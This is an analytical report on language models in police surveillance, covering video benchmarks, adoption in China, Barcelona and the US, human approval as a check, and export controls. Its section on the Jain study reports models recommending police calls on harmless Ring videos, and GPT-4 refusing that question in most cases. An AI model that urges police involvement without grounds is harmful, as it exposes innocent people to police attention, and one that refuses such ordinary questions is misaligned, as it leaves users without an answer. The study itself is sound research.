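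Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, older model. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia and Clemson University, tested 17 models, including much newer ones, mostly on footage from fixed cameras on roads and in warehouses and public spaces. One task asked whether a described event had happened in a clip. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 82 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting real events and rejecting false ones. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised only 51% of real events and wrongly confirmed about a quarter of those that had not happened. The false events were meant to be plausible, so ordinary footage should cause fewer false alarms, but one in four is still far above one in a million.

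Models were weakest at identifying when something happened. The best model's predicted time interval overlapped the true one by 56% on average, measured as the time the two shared divided by the total time they covered together. An officer could use that estimate to find the right part of a recording, but it would be a poor basis for a timeline in court.

Accuracy also varied by setting and was lowest in public spaces, which police would care about most. Cosmos3-Super, an Nvidia model, correctly answered 55% of questions about public spaces, where people's behaviour is least predictable, compared with 72% about traffic and 76% about warehouses.

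Much research on detecting unusual events reports a different figure, the AUC, which is the probability that software scores a randomly chosen abnormal moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%. *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (2026) reached 86.25% on UCF-Crime without any training on such footage, about three points below Li and colleagues' trained system. This is impressive for a general model, but the AUC is not tied to any alert threshold. A system with an AUC of 86% could still flood a command centre with false alerts, because normal moments outnumber abnormal ones by perhaps a million to one.

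### Tests on long recordings

A detective who asks about last week needs a system that can find a few seconds in many hours of footage. Showing the whole recording to a model does not work well. *DramaVQA* (2026), a test using television dramas, gave models up to 512 frames from each video. The best reported model answered 70.8% of all questions correctly but only 35.1% of those about the longest videos. Part of the reason is that 512 frames from a day of footage is one frame every 169 seconds.

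Systems that search first and look closely afterwards do much better. *VideoAtlas* (2026) describes an agent that navigates a recording. With a Gemini model, its accuracy on questions about ten-hour videos was 70.1% in one test, 1.9 points lower than on the original, shorter versions. It used about 307,000 tokens per question, which would cost less than two cents at the price assumed above.

Zhang and colleagues tested their caption search on even longer footage. The table gives results for the more accurate of their two methods, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the answering model.

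| Footage | Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| About an hour | VideoMME-L | 87.0% |
| About an hour | LVBench | 78.2% |
| A week, from a camera that a person wears | EgoLifeQA | 77.6% |
| A week, from a camera that a person wears | EgoMemReason | 44.4% |
| A day to a month | MM-Lifelong | 46.8% |

The two week-long tests differ by 33 points, so the type of question matters as well as the length of the recording. Neither test uses street cameras. A worn camera follows one person through connected activities, while a street camera records thousands of strangers for a few seconds each, so captions of its footage contain much less information about each person.

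Searching every caption from one week took more than a million tokens per question, or about five cents. Across 100,000 cameras, that would cost about $5,000. The researchers' cheaper method searches summaries first and reads more clips only if the model is not confident. It used one twenty-ninth as many tokens and still answered 73.4% of questions correctly, which would reduce the citywide cost to about $170. Police would have little reason to search all the cameras when a place and time would narrow the search to a few dozen.

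### Tests of agents that take several steps

Nguyen and colleagues tested their agent on four traffic cameras, using requests that 50 volunteers wrote in their own words. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found the right vehicles and kept track of each one. The agent scored 44.1, while the best earlier tracker that accepts written descriptions, which was designed for a single camera, scored 18.3. The choice of detector made a large difference, and the agent cannot recover a vehicle that the detector misses. In a separate test on requests that mentioned a location, preventing the agent from asking clarifying questions lowered the score from 47.4 to 35.6, so a vague request from an officer would also make the results much worse.

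The main score checks identity within each camera separately, so the agent loses no points if it finds the right van on two cameras but treats it as two vans. The detective's request depends on linking the two sightings. The test also covered only vehicles, which vary less in shape and colour than people's clothes and do not turn round.

In a smaller comparison, the agent and human viewers both counted the vehicles that matched 30 of the volunteers' requests. Their average errors were almost the same, 30.15 for the agent and 30.50 for the people, but the agent took 948 seconds and the people took 5,268. The comparison is good evidence of the agent's speed. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because errors that large suggest that many of the requests were ambiguous or that the traffic was hard to count.

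*ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding a person from a witness's vague description. The tasks came from 16 cameras in a factory and 16 on a university campus, with 1,273 people in total. The agent could question a simulated witness, filter a database of people's appearance and call a tool with data on how long people take to walk between cameras. If a witness saw the suspect at one door and two minutes later at another, the tool ruled out everyone who could not have made the trip in that time. In one example, it eliminated 16 of 19 candidates in a single call.

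The best agent identified the right person in 76.0% of tasks about where the witness had seen the suspect and 88.2% of tasks about when. Without any tools, GPT-4o's success on the "when" tasks fell from 80.6% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Removing only the walking-time tool lowered it to 31.0%. The language model thus contributed little without good data about the cameras. Cities with well-documented networks therefore have an advantage, but a buyer of a turnkey system may never receive such data.

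Police would probably get lower scores with the same models, because the test was easier than real life. The database already labelled each person's clothing and other features, so no model had to recognise them in video. The simulated witness was always right about the three features it could describe, while real witnesses forget and guess. But the test used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and older models, and current agents are much better at long tasks.

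The agents also failed in different ways. When GPT-4o failed a "when" task, it named the wrong person in 91% of cases and almost never ran out of turns. GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in 46% of its failures. Running out of turns is much safer for the people in the database than naming the wrong person.

### Tests of written reports

An agent's report can also contain events that never happened. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems on 27 published recordings from British police body cameras, totaling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events such as handcuffing or Taser use, with their times, and transcribe the speech. The researchers' own system, which combined several models, performed best overall. Even so, 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recordings, and it attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong speaker.

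The recordings were often dramatic incidents edited by news outlets, and Mustafa and Husain call them a stress test, so routine footage might produce fewer errors. Two AI models drafted the list of true events and human annotators corrected it, which may have favoured systems that make the same kinds of mistakes as those models. Street-camera footage usually has no sound, but it also shakes less than these recordings.

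Every system needed less than 39 seconds to process a minute of video. At 39 seconds, one copy of the software could keep up with only one or two cameras, and 100,000 cameras would need about 65,000 copies. Detailed reports are therefore realistic for clips that a less computing-intensive search has already picked out, but much less so for a whole network.

### Should the police be called?

An older study concerns judgement more than perception. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had shared online. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, as a separate question, whether someone should call the police, and repeated each question three times. Human annotators had judged that 39.4% of the videos showed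 a theft or break-in.

The models rarely reported a crime in the videos. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases, and GPT-4 in 20% of the cases it answered. On videos without a crime, the rates were 38.5% for Gemini, 43.0% for Claude and 11.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times out of five, so its police figures cover a small and possibly unusual part of the videos.

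The two answers are not always contradictory, since a neighbour might sensibly report someone trying car doors without being sure that a crime had occurred. The prompt also described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which invites suspicion. But a model that recommends the police for four in ten harmless visits would be useless as an alarm. Claude and GPT-4 also gave different answers about the police for 77% of the videos.

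Jain and colleagues also tested for bias and found that darker skin did not make the models more likely to recommend calling the police. However, after controlling for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although nobody had told the models where the videos came from. Gemini nevertheless flagged actual crimes more often in mostly white areas, 64.7% of the time compared with 51.8% elsewhere. The measured factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' answers.

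The three models are several generations old, and there appears to be no published repeat of the test with current ones. Scores on event verification suggest that today's models are far better at recognising what a video shows, but they may not be more consistent about when to involve the police. A police force can partly avoid this problem by asking for alerts about visible acts. If the instruction is "Alert me when someone forces a door", an officer can check the alert against the clip. With "Alert me when someone looks suspicious", the model decides what counts as suspicious, and the officer has no clear standard for calling the alert wrong.

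## Where police already use language models

Police in several countries use language models to draft documents, and some can now search video footage by typing a description. Officials and suppliers also describe systems that analyse records and recommend where to send officers, but outsiders have confirmed little of this. There is no documented case of a police force letting a language model act against someone without human approval.

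How much each claim can be trusted depends on its source. A tender shows what an authority wants to buy, but not whether the product arrived or works. Product pages and police announcements are partly advertising, but they show what a seller is ready to offer. Journalists can check such claims with the people who use the equipment. Forecasts are easy to mistake for descriptions of the present, especially when they include vivid scenarios.

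### Paperwork and records

Chinese police forces began announcing language models within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone can download R1 and run it on their own machines, so a police force can use it without sending data to an outside company. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collected several announcements from February 2025. Hangzhou said that its City Brain had integrated R1 to help process data. The police of Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said that their DeepSeek platform could use camera feeds and other sensors to analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Many other police bureaus made similar announcements that year.

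The speed is a reason for doubt, because a force can install a chatbot in a few weeks, but connecting one to live cameras and police databases would normally take much longer. R1 handles only text, so other software would first have to turn the video into written records. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate, and judge that generative AI is still at a relatively early stage in these city systems.

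Cheung and Lau (2025) came to a similar view in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation. They reported that police were trying out DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the ground. Most of these projects were pilots, and police mainly used the model for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The judgement is plausible but weakly sourced. Its footnote cites a 2024 book on Chinese surveillance by the political scientist Minxin Pei, published before R1 existed. The accounts of more ambitious uses come from Chinese policing and security journals, which mix descriptions of pilots with arguments for adopting the model.

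Firmer evidence about paperwork comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users type. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the company's ban of an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics in China and abroad. The case shows that someone close to the police used a language model for routine office writing, even for highly sensitive work, but one person's use of a foreign chatbot does not show what a whole force has adopted.

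### China's camera upgrade

The Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) describes what Chinese police are buying for their cameras, based on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. The upgrade began in 2024, when the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, directed police to modernise their equipment and move towards "predictive policing", which means acting on signs of trouble before a crime happens. His directive followed a series of violent attacks in public places.

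In one of the tenders, Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that detects abnormal behaviour and raises alerts. In another, police in Datong asked for a long list of Hikvision equipment, including cameras that identify a person's gender, posture and clothing.

Neither description requires a language model, since conventional recognition software can label clothing and raise an alert when someone climbs a fence. The evidence for language models comes from interviews. A Hikvision executive told the newspaper that police can now type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and the system finds the footage. The previous system could retrieve footage automatically only if the operator had a matching image. Industry executives said that forces with upgraded systems, notably in Hangzhou, saw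 an immediate benefit: "It saves a lot of time". The executives have products to sell, and nobody has published how often the search finds the right person. But the claim is modest, and tests of similar software make it believable.

According to *海康，被AI改写* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体, Hikvision also demonstrated the technology at a Shanghai trade fair in July, where visitors asked one of its cameras what kind of scene it was looking at and whether there were any safety risks, and the answers appeared on a screen. Interpreting a scene at a brightly lit stand is much easier than on a street at night.

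Search by description does not achieve what the minister asked for. Pei told the Financial Times that the old system was reactive and poor at reading the intentions of people whom police were not already watching. Searching for "man in a grey jacket" helps police once a witness has described an attacker, but it cannot identify him beforehand if he has no record and has given no visible sign of his plans. Hikvision and Huawei also sell alerts for erratic driving, growing crowds and people lingering by bridges. These could prevent some deaths, but they detect behaviour that has already started.

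The budgets suggest that districts are adding to the existing camera network rather than building a new one. The 12 tenders for which Olcott gives figures ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. China has roughly 2,800 county-level districts, so even if each spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 28 billion yuan. Analysts put spending on the first generation of cameras, from the mid-2010s, at 300 billion yuan. The total could end up well above this estimate, because a district may issue several tenders and one person familiar with Hikvision's business expects spending to rise quickly.

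Money is also a reason for the slow start. New AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have paid late or not at all for earlier contracts. Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, which a person with direct knowledge attributed to payment problems. Some authorities therefore keep their cameras and replace only the servers that collect the feeds before they reach the data centre. The new servers, which the industry calls "AI PCs", reduce cloud computing bills by analysing the video locally.

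Official accounts describe the results with far more confidence. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases in China fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main cause. Like Huawei's figure for Kenya, this one has no comparison area. Given the small budgets, AI is unlikely to explain much of a nationwide fall within a year of the directive.

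### What users of ChatGPT asked for

OpenAI's reports on banned accounts show surveillance tools at the planning stage, which tenders rarely do. The sample is narrow because OpenAI sees only people who used its own product, which is not officially available in China. OpenAI also says that the activity looked like individual use rather than adoption by an institution.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts, probably originating in China, that worked on a tool for monitoring social media. The users wrote sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and pick out calls to demonstrate over human rights in China. They claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could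 not verify these claims, which a supplier looking for customers would have an incentive to make.

One user asked ChatGPT to fix software that relied mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download and that is small enough to run on a good home computer. If the software worked, banning the accounts cut its developers off from ChatGPT but did not stop the software from running.

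OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes another user, probably linked to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn of journeys by people whom the authorities class as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the tool, and OpenAI does not know whether anyone built it. Such a warning would not need a language model, and neither did most flags in the Xinjiang police app.

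Language models would make a bigger difference where the material is text or speech. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese authorities are developing, and in some cases testing, models that analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle these languages too poorly for this. Companies have little incentive to improve them for so few customers, so the state is paying for the work. The stated aim is to monitor communications in text, video and audio.

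### Use outside China and exports

Barcelona is the clearest reported case of a Chinese company running such a system abroad. The computer maker Lenovo operates a product there that lets police and city staff search and summarise large amounts of video, according to *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025). Weber does not report how many cameras it covers, or whether the police use it as much as other city departments do. The buyer is a city in a democracy with strict data protection law, so the market for these tools extends beyond authoritarian governments.

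Hikvision also promotes its large models to foreign customers. Its English-language press release *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), issued a little over a year after the models' launch, advertises higher accuracy, lower costs and easier interaction. The release shows that the features are on offer, but not that any foreign police force has bought them.

There is no well-documented example of a safe city package abroad that included a language model from the start. Most of the export contracts described earlier date from before 2020, when such models were not yet useful for video. An existing customer could add one as some Chinese districts do, by replacing the servers and keeping the cameras. This would be hard to spot from outside, since new servers are less visible than thousands of new cameras. Distributors rather than Hikvision itself bid for the Chinese contracts that Olcott examined.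 If the same happens abroad, researchers who search procurement records for the manufacturer's name among the bidders will miss these sales.

American police have similar products from their own suppliers. Flock Safety, which makes number plate readers, markets a search function that accepts typed descriptions of vehicles. Axon, which makes body cameras, introduced a tool in 2024 that drafts police reports from the camera's audio. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), written for a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, lists automated report writing among the tools already supporting police work. It also criticises discussing and governing all such tools as one category. Doing so would group a force that uses AI to tidy up reports with one that uses it to search a city's cameras, although only the second has gained a new way to find people.

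Poor records limit what police can do with these tools. *AI in Policing*, from the National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, cites a 2024 RAND study that found police information scattered across incompatible systems and often incomplete or wrong. A language-model agent might be able to gather information from these systems, but it could not correct a wrong address, and might copy it into a fluent report where nobody questions it.

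Britain has set up a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI. *Police.AI*, published by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, argues that a new name alone will not be enough for forces to get useful tools at a reasonable cost.

### From advice to action

The word "agent" doesn't reliably indicate what a system can do by itself. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes an "AI agent" that a Shanghai subdistrict helped to develop and previewed at a conference this summer. It answers residents' spoken questions from local databases and includes maps of public services and security. Judging by that description, it is closer to a voice information service than to the agents in the previous section.

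According to Ryan and colleagues, a 2023 tender from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, sought a platform that would process about 2,300 video sources, raise alarms when crowds gathered and pass those alarms to the district's City Brain. For minor offences such as illegal parking and unlicensed street selling, the platform would "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law". Ryan and colleagues could not establish what this means in practice, but suggest that the system might issue fines electronically. Speed cameras have long led to fines in much the same way. The contract, which went to Baidu, specified image-recognition software. Pudong has not announced how its City Brain uses language models.

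Lenovo's Urban Super Intelligent System, introduced in March 2025, comes closest to a city system that acts through language-model agents. Weber describes a "superagent" that coordinates agents for transport, commerce and public security, and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first cities, and people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber's examples of the agents in practice concern traffic, sales and passenger numbers. Weber presents the policing example, in which the superagent punishes everyone who joined a protest, as hypothetical.

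The most dramatic claims are about robots. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, reported from a police technology expo in Jiangsu province this September, where a company displayed a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Its makers trained it to respond to more than 200 scenarios without an operator. A trade-show demonstration is not evidence that police use it this way. Weber quotes the police maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders" and reports that, as of late 2025, police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. A false alert on a screen wastes a few minutes of an officer's time, but the same error by this robot could trap a harmless person in a net.

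The table sets out how far the evidence reaches at each step.

| Step | Best-documented example | Kind of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | Report-writing tools in the United States; DeepSeek in Chinese bureaus | Research reports, OpenAI's account data | In use |
| Text-based video search | Hikvision's upgraded systems; Lenovo's in Barcelona | Journalism, interviews with suppliers, one expert's account | In use in some cities, with no published accuracy |
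| Alerts about behaviour | Yaodu's 175 cameras | Tender | Authorities are buying it, but it needs no language model |
| Analysing records to advise officers | Weiyuan County, Hangzhou | Police and city announcements | Probably at an early stage |
| Carrying out decisions that a person has approved | Lenovo's system in Wuyishan and Yichang | One expert's account | Reported for city management, with no known policing case |
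| Acting against a person without approval | Net-firing robot dog | Trade show | No documented police use |

Human approval separates the last two steps, and it can be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Hong Kong's police, like those Weber describes, promise that officers will assess whatever the software flags. But an official who can reject a recommendation only with extra effort, or at some personal risk, will tend to accept it. In a Shanghai system that Ryan and colleagues describe, a prosecutor who disagrees with a language model's recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official, but can agree without doing either. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow the IJOP platform without question, although early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk.

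A second check on recommendations would not have to be burdensome. For example, the Shanghai system could also require written reasons when a prosecutor follows the model's advice to imprison someone. A reviewer could then tell whether the prosecutor had considered the case or just clicked to approve the recommendation. Without such records, the best available sign of how much the human step matters would be the number of recommendations that officials reject, which no police force appears to publish.

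### Forecasts of autonomous cities

Weber's 2025 essay on DeepSeek divides the history of Chinese surveillance into three stages. In the first, technology showed the authorities where people were. In the second, which began in the mid-2010s, systems such as City Brain started to suggest responses. Weber thinks a third stage is beginning, in which AI acts for the authorities. An agent might cancel the holiday booking of someone the state has banned from travelling, or phone activists after a protest to warn them. Weber expects that officers would still have to confirm each action, but that many would do so out of habit.

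These scenarios depend more on access to other systems than on the model's ability. To cancel train tickets automatically, the police need a list of names, a link to the booking system, the authority to use it and a simple rule. Language models would matter more for the telephone calls, because they could hold thousands of conversations that now require an officer each. The forecast is therefore more convincing for intimidation by phone than for travel bans, which a government with access to booking systems could already automate.

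Suppliers and research institutes are also planning new systems. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for one that would flag incidents as they start to develop and review footage of any it missed to do better next time. Over the past year, state and private institutions across China have proposed variations that would add satellite images, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. It is not clear from the patents and proposals how many of these systems will be built.

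The American AI company Anthropic warned in a policy paper this year that if China continues to close the gap in computing power, it could catch up technologically by 2028 and greatly expand AI-powered surveillance and repression, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from policies that hold them back, though this does not make the warning wrong.

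The two halves of the forecast need different amounts of computing. China can search its cameras by description without matching the best American models, since Hikvision already sells the function and small models can handle much of the searching. Covering the whole network would take much more. Weber puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million. At the price assumed in the previous section, a model that read one frame from each of them every ten seconds would cost about $91 million a day, or $33 billion a year. The annual figure is about three quarters of the 300 billion yuan total cost of the first generation of cameras. Chips inside the cameras could do the work more cheaply, and police do not need to watch every car park. But the estimate supports Anthropic's view that computing power affects how far this surveillance can spread.

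### The people behind the system

The main evidence that China is not an automated police state is the number of people its security system still employs. Pei argues that a network of millions of informers, many of them unpaid, has done more than cameras or AI to help Beijing suppress dissent. Weber accepts that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and that cameras and software cannot yet do this. Cheung and Lau describe local police bureaus as extraordinarily labour-intensive.

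Even online work, which should be the easiest to automate, still needs many people. The campaign that OpenAI uncovered in February 2026 appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, along with AI models run on the operators' own computers. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that AI does much of the censorship but companies still rely on people for cultural and political judgement, a reliance they expect to shrink. Language models have improved a lot since most of this evidence appeared, so it is a better guide to how the system began than to how it will develop.

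Organisation may prove a more lasting obstacle than labour. *The Future of China's AI-Driven Internal Security* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a RAND report published on 30 November, argues that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. It describes AI platforms as a way to work around this problem rather than restructure the bureaucracy, and warns that the technology may create new vulnerabilities. According to Weber, the platforms appeal to Beijing because local officials play down riots and exaggerate successes, while camera feeds reach the centre without passing through those officials. But if city leaders choose the software, set its alert thresholds and decide which feeds to connect, they can still shape what Beijing sees.

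A cycling craze in 2024 showed the limits of visual surveillance. Tens of thousands of students in Henan province rode the 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night, some of them waving Chinese flags. According to Weber, the authorities had weeks to follow the rides with cameras and drones, yet the scale still shocked them. The riders were not hiding, so better recognition software would have added little. The police needed to judge how many more students would join and whether a harmless outing could turn into a protest, and they could not learn either from the footage.

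## Export controls

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical help abroad. Officials can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse it. Democracies have used these controls to try to keep surveillance technology away from repressive police forces. The controls fit integrated platforms badly, because governments wrote most of the rules for single products, whereas a supplier assembles a platform in the buyer's city.

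### What triggers a licence

The first possible trigger for export controls is the product. A company needs a licence to export anything on a government's control list. The EU's list has more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The list draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 governments on controlling arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. The cameras, servers and database software in a platform are mostly ordinary goods that hospitals and shops also buy, so few are on such lists.

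A licence requirement can also depend on the buyer. The United States keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. This works only if officials know who the real customer is, but police can buy through a distributor or a telecoms company.

An end-use control, also called a catch-all, depends on what the buyer will do with a product, even if the product is not on a control list. Its weakness is that the use can change after the sale. Uganda ordered its cameras after gunmen killed a police officer, and police used them against protest suspects in 2020. If the exporter had asked about their purpose when the contract was signed, Uganda could have truthfully answered that they were for fighting crime.

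### The American Entity List

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in the repression in Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 20 police bodies and eight companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the face recognition developers Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. Exporters need a licence to send them anything that falls under American export rules, and the department reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The main exceptions are items such as equipment that protects against chemical or biological agents, which it considers case by case.

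The listing restricts only what Hikvision can obtain, such as American chips and software. It doesn't stop the company from selling its own cameras to police anywhere in the world. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, described a similarly narrow aim when he said that the listing would ensure American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. A control could achieve that aim even if all the cameras in Xinjiang stayed in place.

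Hikvision has survived its addition to the US Entity List. Seven years later, Chinese police still ask for its equipment in tenders, and it advertises its large AI models to foreign customers. The listing may have raised its costs or slowed its growth, but total sales cannot show whether it did, because Chinese local governments also ran short of money in these years and some countries stopped buying its cameras. A better test would compare Hikvision's product launches and prices with those of a similar Chinese company that was not on the list.

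It is also unclear how far the listed companies have replaced American parts. Camera parts should be easier to replace than those in servers for large AI models, because many firms make image sensors and simple processors, while the servers depend on a few chip designers. Moscow offers indirect evidence, since its face recognition network has kept growing even though Nvidia and Intel said they stopped supplying Russia in 2022. Its operators may have relied on older chips, imported new ones through third countries or found substitutes.

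Lists of names also have gaps. Tiandy, the camera maker that offered Uyghur tracking and had a partnership with Intel, was not among the eight companies. A committee of government departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

### The American proposal on face recognition

In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have come much closer to covering platforms. The text in the Federal Register (2024) has three parts:

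- Exporters would need a licence to send any product on the American control list to police and other security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo or a similar restriction.
- Americans would need a licence to support particular security bodies that the department had named, even if no American product was involved.
- Face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning would join the control list, along with the software that matches faces.

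The first part covers any body, including municipal ones, with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and private companies that do such work for it. Buying through a contractor would therefore not avoid the rule if the exporter knew who the final user was. But the rule would not have applied to police in Uganda, Zambia, Ecuador or Serbia, because those countries were not under an American arms embargo.

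The face recognition control would have reached many more countries. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call the category the department chose for it strict. The control would not have covered software that only detects people or objects, or systems that unlock phones, cars and buildings.

When the department asked for views in 2020, 11 of the 22 respondents preferred controls on users and uses to a longer product list. Exporters argued that such products are common and have many uses, and that a list soon goes out of date. They had a commercial interest in fewer licences, but their argument about common products with many uses is correct and applies to most of a platform. It is weaker for software that matches faces in a crowd, which has few uses outside security. The department expected the rule to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications, so the burden would have been small.

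The department extended the comment deadline to 15 October 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). No final rule appears to have followed. Since 2020, American officials have been able to consider human rights in licence decisions for any controlled product, but this policy does not affect products that need no licence.

### The European definition

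Since September 2021, the EU's Regulation 2021/821 has controlled "cyber-surveillance items", which are dual-use products "specially designed" for watching people covertly using data taken from computer or telecommunication systems. The control list includes some of these items, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. Article 5 adds an end-use control for the rest. An exporter needs a licence if a national authority has told it that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter who is aware that a product is intended for such use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

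An authority can act if a product "may be" intended for repression, but an exporter's duty begins only with positive knowledge that it is. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission published as its own recommendation, set out this reading. A theoretical risk isn't enough to trigger the duty, but a company still has to check its customer. Warning signs include reports that police have misused a similar product.

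Under the guidelines, whether a platform counts as a cyber-surveillance item can depend on whether it is assessed in parts or as a whole. Cameras that film public spaces are not cyber-surveillance items, even at high resolution. Face recognition software that analyses stored video could be one, but only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. A complete system in which cameras work with AI could also qualify. A company is therefore much more likely to avoid the rule if it ships the parts separately than if it sells the complete system, even though the police end up with the same equipment.

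The word "covert" causes the most difficulty. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, doubts that software fed by publicly visible cameras could meet the definition. The guidelines partly address this by saying that surveillance in a public place can count as covert if the operator uses the data for purposes other than those people know about, which is close to a definition of repurposing. The ski resort gates in Zhangjiakou would be an example, since skiers had no reason to expect their photographs in a police file. But the design test depends on why the manufacturer made the product, and repurposing usually happens later. A system made for crime control and then used to trace protesters could therefore count as covert surveillance but fail the design test.

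The table applies the European guidelines and the unadopted American proposal to the same parts.

| Part of a platform | EU guidelines | US proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Outside the definition | No new control on ordinary cameras |
| Face recognition software | Covered if designed mainly for covert surveillance | On the control list |
| Software that only detects people or objects | Same design test | Exempt from the face recognition control |
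| Complete system with AI | Could be covered | On the list if it includes face recognition for mass surveillance |

An EU member state can control exports that the common list does not cover. According to SIPRI, the national lists of Germany and Spain include systems that store surveillance data for police. A government that found the EU definition too narrow could add face recognition to its own list.

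### What European licences show

EU governments rarely refuse licences to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024 they received 320 applications, issued 293 licences and refused 13 (about 4%), according to the European Commission. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20 (about 6%). These low rates are not evidence of a strict regime, but they do not prove that officials are careless either, because companies may not apply for sales they expect a government to block, and many buyers may be harmless.

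At most 23 of the 320 applications can have concerned face recognition, because the other 297 were for phone interception systems, communication monitoring software and intrusion software, which breaks into devices. The 23 also cover internet surveillance, phone forensics and all products that are not on the list. SIPRI judged in October 2024 that governments and exporters had made only limited use of Article 5, probably because companies did not know how to apply it.

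The Commission reports products and destinations separately, so the published figures do not show which product went to which country. It says that so few companies export these items that a combined table could reveal their identity. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes an attempt to fill the gap with freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. Seven supplied data, but France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Greece, which are among the largest exporters, did not.

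The data received include sales that are hard to reconcile with the regulation. In 2022, Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan, after security researchers had documented the Azerbaijani government spying on journalists. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry replied that it had assessed the risk of human rights violations and found none, although the Rwandan authorities had reportedly used spyware against dissidents for years. The records do not identify the seller or the product, and they do not show that anyone used these exports against a journalist.

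EU governments must consider a country's human rights record and refuse an export licence when there is a clear risk of internal repression, but a bad record is not an automatic bar, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026). Each national authority decides what counts as a clear risk, so similar rules can produce very different decisions. Bulgarian law requires a licence for unlisted items that meet the conditions of Article 5, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

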